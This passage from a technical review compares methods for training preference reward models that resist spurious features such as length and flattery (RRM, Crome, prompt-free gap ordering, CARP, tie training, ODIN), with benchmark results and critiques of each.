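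The Safety gains may have little to do with spurious features. Gemini 2.0 Flash has had safety training, and its judgment enters the data when it makes an answer better or worse. RRM only rearranges existing text, so it can't add such knowledge. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the pairwise Gemma-2-9B-IT experiment with a weaker, open rewriter, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Crome's lead over RRM on the RewardBench average fell from 5.3 points to 2.6, and Crome scored 3.3 points below RRM on Chat Hard. They take the remaining lead as a sign that Crome's gains don't come only from the rewriter's knowledge. But the lead halved, and even the weaker rewriter is three times the size of the reward model. A better control would have the same language model label an equal number of ordinary preference pairs.

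On reWordBench's altered items, Crome with the open rewriter scored 67.90% and RRM scored 64.68%. Most of this difference existed before the alterations. From RewardBench to reWordBench, accuracy fell by 17.3 points for Crome and 17.9 for RRM, so Crome was more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to the changes.

Crome did make a clear difference when used to pick responses. GPT-4 preferred Crome's picks to RRM's about twice as often as the reverse. On WildGuardTest, Crome let through far fewer harmful responses than RRM, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed at a similar level.

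### On-topic and off-topic ties

Srivastava and colleagues also compared several ways of making the ties. In a content-aligned tie, the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping the rejected answer's style. In a paraphrase tie, it rewords a single answer. Both kinds keep the original prompt, so the two answers are on topic and, if the rewrite works, equally good.

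Every version with ties beat a version trained only on the original and rewritten pairs. Ties under an unrelated prompt gave the best RewardBench average, while content-aligned ties gave the best result on reWordBench. An equal mix of the two wasn't the best on either benchmark.

RRM's policies, by contrast, did about as well without ties. This may be because RRM's contrastive negatives are balanced, whereas Crome's rewritten pairs can favour longer answers and need something to offset that.

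The reWordBench result is also relevant to the loophole in RRM's ties, where a model can satisfy them by rewarding a feature only in on-topic answers. Content-aligned ties close this loophole because they penalise the feature in on-topic answers too. But they depend on rewriting an answer, and if the rewritten answer is still slightly worse than the chosen one, the tie trains the model to ignore a real difference in quality. Ties under an unrelated prompt avoid this error because they need no rewriting.

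### Postponing pairs

Mao and colleagues change which existing pairs the reward model trains on first, without adding new ones. They choose these using the prompt-free gap, their estimate of how much the model would prefer one response to the other regardless of the prompt.

At each step, the algorithm draws pairs from the dataset and estimates the prompt-free gap of each. It trains on pairs whose gap is below a threshold and returns the rest to the pool up to a limited number of times. To set the threshold, it splits recent gaps into a low and a high cluster and keeps a moving average of the boundary between them.

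Suppose the model has learned to add 1.4 points for length. The prompt-free gap is then about +1.4 for a pair in which the longer response won and about −1.4 for a pair in which the shorter one won. With a threshold near zero, the method trains on the second pair and postpones the first. This shrinks the length bonus and brings the two gaps closer together, until the method no longer favours the second pair.

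On Mao and colleagues' length-biased dataset, the method raised the RewardBench average from 50.6% to 55.8%. Ordinary training scored lower than 55.8% even on the unaltered pairs.

Mao and colleagues compared their method with RRM on 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow's mixture. Their method averaged 82% to RRM's 77% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 75% to RRM's 70% with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The gains were three points in Chat Hard, six in Safety and seven in Reasoning with Llama, and four, four and eleven with Mistral. Unlike Crome, the method improved on RRM in Chat Hard with both models, and it did so without using a stronger language model.

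The next table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for policies that used reward models trained on SHP. Each cell gives the win rate for RRM, then for Mao and colleagues' method.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5 → 40.6 | 40.9 → 42.3 |
| Best of 4 | 35.3 → 38.5 | 38.4 → 45.0 |
| Best of 32 | 41.1 → 44.7 | 44.9 → 48.3 |

The DPO differences are small enough to be due to chance. The best-of-N results are more interesting, because RRM's raw win rates were no better than the ordinary model's. Mao and colleagues' method raised both raw and length-corrected win rates, so its picks must have been better in a way that didn't depend on the length correction.

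The prompt-free part of the gap may not be what matters. Reward gaps tend to persist when the prompt is swapped, so postponing pairs with a large prompt-free gap will often postpone pairs the model already gets right by a wide margin. Concentrating on hard pairs can help by itself. Mao and colleagues argue that the two rules differ when a pair has a large prompt-free gap but a small prompt-related one. How much of the gain their theory can explain depends on how common such pairs are in real data.

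The rule also prioritizes mislabelled pairs. If an annotator mistakenly preferred a garbled answer to a clear one, the prompt-free gap is strongly negative, so the pair goes straight into training. RRM's filter has the same fault.

### Guessing the prompt from the response

Reward models trained with contrastive negatives learn relevance from examples. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues instead measure relevance with a separate model. Their method, CARP, is based on the idea that a relevant answer should contain enough information to recover the prompt.

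A sparse autoencoder first turns the response into a list of features, of which 192 are active. A linear decoder then uses those features to predict an embedding of the prompt. The squared error of the prediction is the relevance score, so a lower score means a more relevant response. To make the decoder ignore style, Lu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by different language models. The four responses share a subject but differ in style, so style is little help in predicting the prompt.

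A test of the score used 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each chosen response to be either longer or more flattering while keeping the facts. The original had the lower error 87.7% of the time. With only one response per prompt in training, the figure fell to 79.3%. Using four times as many prompts raised it only to 83.3%, so the variety of responses mattered more than the number of examples.

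When the same decoder compared the chosen response with the rejected one, it favoured the chosen one 48.7% of the time, no better than chance, and 47% of the time on the mathematics pairs. A wrong solution shows which problem it answers as clearly as a right one does. The relevance score therefore can't replace preference labels, and neither can contrastive negatives.

Lu and colleagues see the two results as evidence that the score captures the prompt's intent and ignores style, but the first result doesn't quite fit that reading. If style had no effect, an original and a rewrite with the same content would get about the same error, and each would win about half the time. The original won 87.7% of the time, so the rewriting does affect the score. The score may penalise filler that dilutes the content, which would be useful, or it may respond to some other trace of GPT-4o-mini. It doesn't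 seem to penalise length as such, because its correlation with the number of tokens was only about 0.01.

To train the reward model, Lu and colleagues add the score to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r))

Here r_c and r_r are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, s_c and s_r are their errors, and k is a constant. If the chosen response has the lower error, the added term is negative, so the reward model needs a larger r_c − r_r to reach the same loss. A model that fits the data perfectly outputs the ordinary reward minus k times the error.

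The constant k is very large. It is 64,000 for the 9B model, so a difference of 0.005 in the errors shifts the reward gap by 320 points, when a gap of 3 points already means 95% confidence. Lu and colleagues switch the term off for the roughly 7% of training pairs that exceed that difference in the unfavourable direction. For many other pairs, the term must outweigh any normal gap. The loss then trains the model at nearly full strength on pairs where the chosen response is more relevant than the rejected one, and hardly at all on pairs where it is less relevant. The score therefore probably acts more as a filter on the training pairs than as a small correction to the reward.

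The switch exists for safety reasons. A refusal contains little about the dangerous request, so it scores as off topic, while harmful instructions score as a close match. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still do worse than ordinary training on safety tasks, as it does here. All the models in the table were trained on 70,000 pairs from RLHFlow's mixture.

| Base model | Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
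|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Ordinary | 97.77 | 54.82 | 83.24 | 66.18 | 75.50 |
| 2B | RRM | 96.37 | 57.24 | 68.92 | 79.52 | 75.51 |
| 2B | CARP | 96.93 | 58.99 | 79.05 | 71.56 | 76.63 |
| 9B | Ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.09 |
| 9B | RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 84.38 |
| 9B | CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 85.42 |

CARP leads RRM by about a point in both averages, but only because RRM lost 9 to 14 points on Safety. RRM has the higher average over the other three categories with both base models. If every test pair counts equally, RRM leads with the 2B model, by 75.51 to 74.54, and CARP leads with the 9B model, by 86.83 to 85.93.

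RRM's Safety score fell here, although it usually rose in other comparisons on the same mixture. This may be because Lu and colleagues replaced the tie loss with the squared difference between the two rewards. When the rewards differ by 4 points, the tie loss pushes them together with strength 0.48, while a squared difference of equal weight pushes with strength 8. Some of RRM's ties wrongly match a safe answer with an unsafe one. Those pairs are likely to have large gaps, so the squared difference would increase the harm they do.

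A smaller test measured sensitivity to topic more directly. Lu and colleagues made two longer versions of each of a set of helpful answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly. The ordinary 9B model preferred the on-topic version 50% of the time, and CARP preferred it 64.2% of the time. Including RRM in this test would have been useful, because random negatives may be too obviously off-topic to teach a model to notice slight drift.

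### Ties between equally good answers

Tie training uses the idea behind content-aligned ties without the rest of Crome. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and pick the winner of each pair at random. They study DPO, but reward models use the same logistic loss.

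Their analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of causal features, which determine quality, and spurious ones. It identifies two ways a spurious feature can gain weight: mean bias, where chosen responses have more of the feature on average, and leakage, where the feature rises and falls with a causal one, so the model attributes some of the causal feature's effect to it. Balancing the data removes only mean bias. The same is true of *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method that cancels the average difference in style between chosen and rejected answers and relies on short training to limit leakage.

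Moya and colleagues prove that either mechanism "generically" leaves some weight on spurious features, however much data there is. One important exception is when annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model in which only the causal features count, and the trained model can measure those features exactly. The ordinary loss is then lowest at the annotators' own weights, which are zero for every spurious feature. Mean bias and leakage are both present in such data, but their effects cancel. A spurious feature keeps its weight only if it helps predict the label in a way the model's causal features don't. This is probably common, because real models measure quality imperfectly and length can help predict the part they miss.

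Ties reduce the weight because any gap between two equally good answers must come from spurious features. If a fraction α of the training pairs are ordinary, and the spurious differences have variance λ₀ in ordinary pairs and σ² in ties, the remaining weight is at most

α λ₀ / (α λ₀ + (1 − α) σ²)

of what it was. With 25% ties and five times the variance, that is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25) = 37.5%. The bound assumes small gaps and the same variance for every spurious feature, and simulations with linear models matched it.

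In the main experiment with a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct recommends one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating affect which hotel is better. Other features, such as the building's age, lobby size and number of employees, don't, but they correlate almost perfectly with quality in the training data. The test sets keep this correlation, remove it or reverse it.

| Training | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
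|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| DPO with ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

The ties recovered most of the accuracy lost when the correlation was reversed, and didn't lower accuracy when it held. Some of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the ties well. The same number of ties with little contrast in the spurious fields raised accuracy on the reversed test to 77%, which was more than half of the full improvement. Adding ordinary pairs doesn't seem to have the same effect. In a simulation with a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% as ordinary pairs were added, but rose to about 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

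This is stronger evidence of reduced reliance than a higher RewardBench score, because the test changes only the spurious features. But the hotels are artificial, so the experimenters knew which fields were spurious and how good each hotel was, and could make ties at will. Moya and colleagues say that near-ties are good enough, and that making ties systematically at scale is still unsolved.

Asking annotators which answers are equally good can preserve the bias it is supposed to remove. Suppose annotators give an answer an extra half point for every hundred words. They will call two answers equal when one is a hundred words longer but half a point worse. A reward model trained to score such pairs equally will learn to give the same credit for length. RRM's ties avoid this because nobody judges the answers.

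### Which ties to keep

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ask how to choose ties when training on all of them would be too expensive. A tie changes the model more when the model scores its two answers further apart, so a tie whose answers already score the same has no effect. Some ties make the model rely more on spurious features overall, because reducing the weight on one feature can increase the weight on another that is correlated with it.

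Calculating each tie's effect exactly requires knowing the spurious features and how the loss curves around its minimum. A simpler rule keeps the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best rule based on gaps alone if the amount of tie training is small and the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary pairs.

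They tested the rule on a new hotel task and on safety pairs in which the safe answer usually had more emojis. The test sets reversed the correlation. With 500 ties, choosing them by gap gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels, compared with 74.6% when they were chosen at random. On the safety pairs, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. On hotels, 300 ties chosen by gap did better than 750 chosen at random.

RRM's filter is a rougher version of this rule, since it keeps ties whose gap exceeds about 0.85 points. The result somewhat supports that choice and suggests that RRM could keep fewer ties by ranking them by gap. But the proof requires the two answers to be equally good. If some pairs are wrongly labeled as ties, as can happen with RRM in safety data, the largest gaps may belong to the pairs where one answer is most clearly better.

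### Penalising a named feature

If developers know which feature is the problem, they can target it directly. ODIN gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, and policy training uses only the quality output. Other methods add a length penalty to DPO's loss. These methods need little extra computation, but each feature needs its own measurement, and developers would not have thought to measure some features, such as mentions of goblins. Lu and colleagues left ODIN out of their comparison because it deals only with length.

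A fixed length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for two equally long answers, even if one needs its length and the other is padded. Removing every correlation between reward and length avoids this, but if longer answers in the data are better on average, it also removes some of the reward for quality.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a kernel method, based on a mathematical measure of similarity, that treats verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples of one problem instead of correcting each separately.

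### Costs and combinations

The methods differ in what developers need before they can start.

| Method | What developers must have | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Responses to varied prompts | Several times as many training pairs |
| Crome | A language model that can identify and change what matters in an answer | Rewriting, then training on more pairs |
| Postponing pairs | A reward model that scores each response separately | Scoring each pair under many prompts |
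| CARP | A sparse autoencoder and several responses per prompt | 60,000 generated responses and under an hour of decoder training |
| Tie training | Pairs known to be equally good | Making or checking the ties |
| ODIN and length penalties | The name of the feature and a way to measure it | Very little |

Most of these methods could also use contrastive negatives. Crome is the simplest case, because its rewritten pairs and RRM's negatives can go into the same loss. The negatives require no new writing and might recover the points that Crome loses on Chat Hard. On-topic ties would also complement the negatives well, since the negatives train the model to prefer relevant answers and the ties reduce the weight of spurious features in those answers.

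Mao and colleagues' ordering could replace RRM's filter. When a long unrelated response loses to a short relevant one, a model biased towards length gives the pair a negative prompt-free gap, so the ordering would place the pair early in training. RRM's filter also favours such pairs, but it needs a finished reward model to find them. The ordering uses the model being trained, so it adjusts as that model's biases change.

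CARP would need an adjustment for contrastive pairs. The unrelated response has a much higher error than the relevant one, so with k at 64,000 the loss would keep updating the model on the pair long after the model had learned to get it right, and easy negatives would dominate training. Setting k to zero for these pairs would avoid this.

Adding ODIN's length correction to RRM could make the reward model prefer answers that are too short, because RRM's filtered data already favour slightly shorter responses. Developers who combine the two should check for this.
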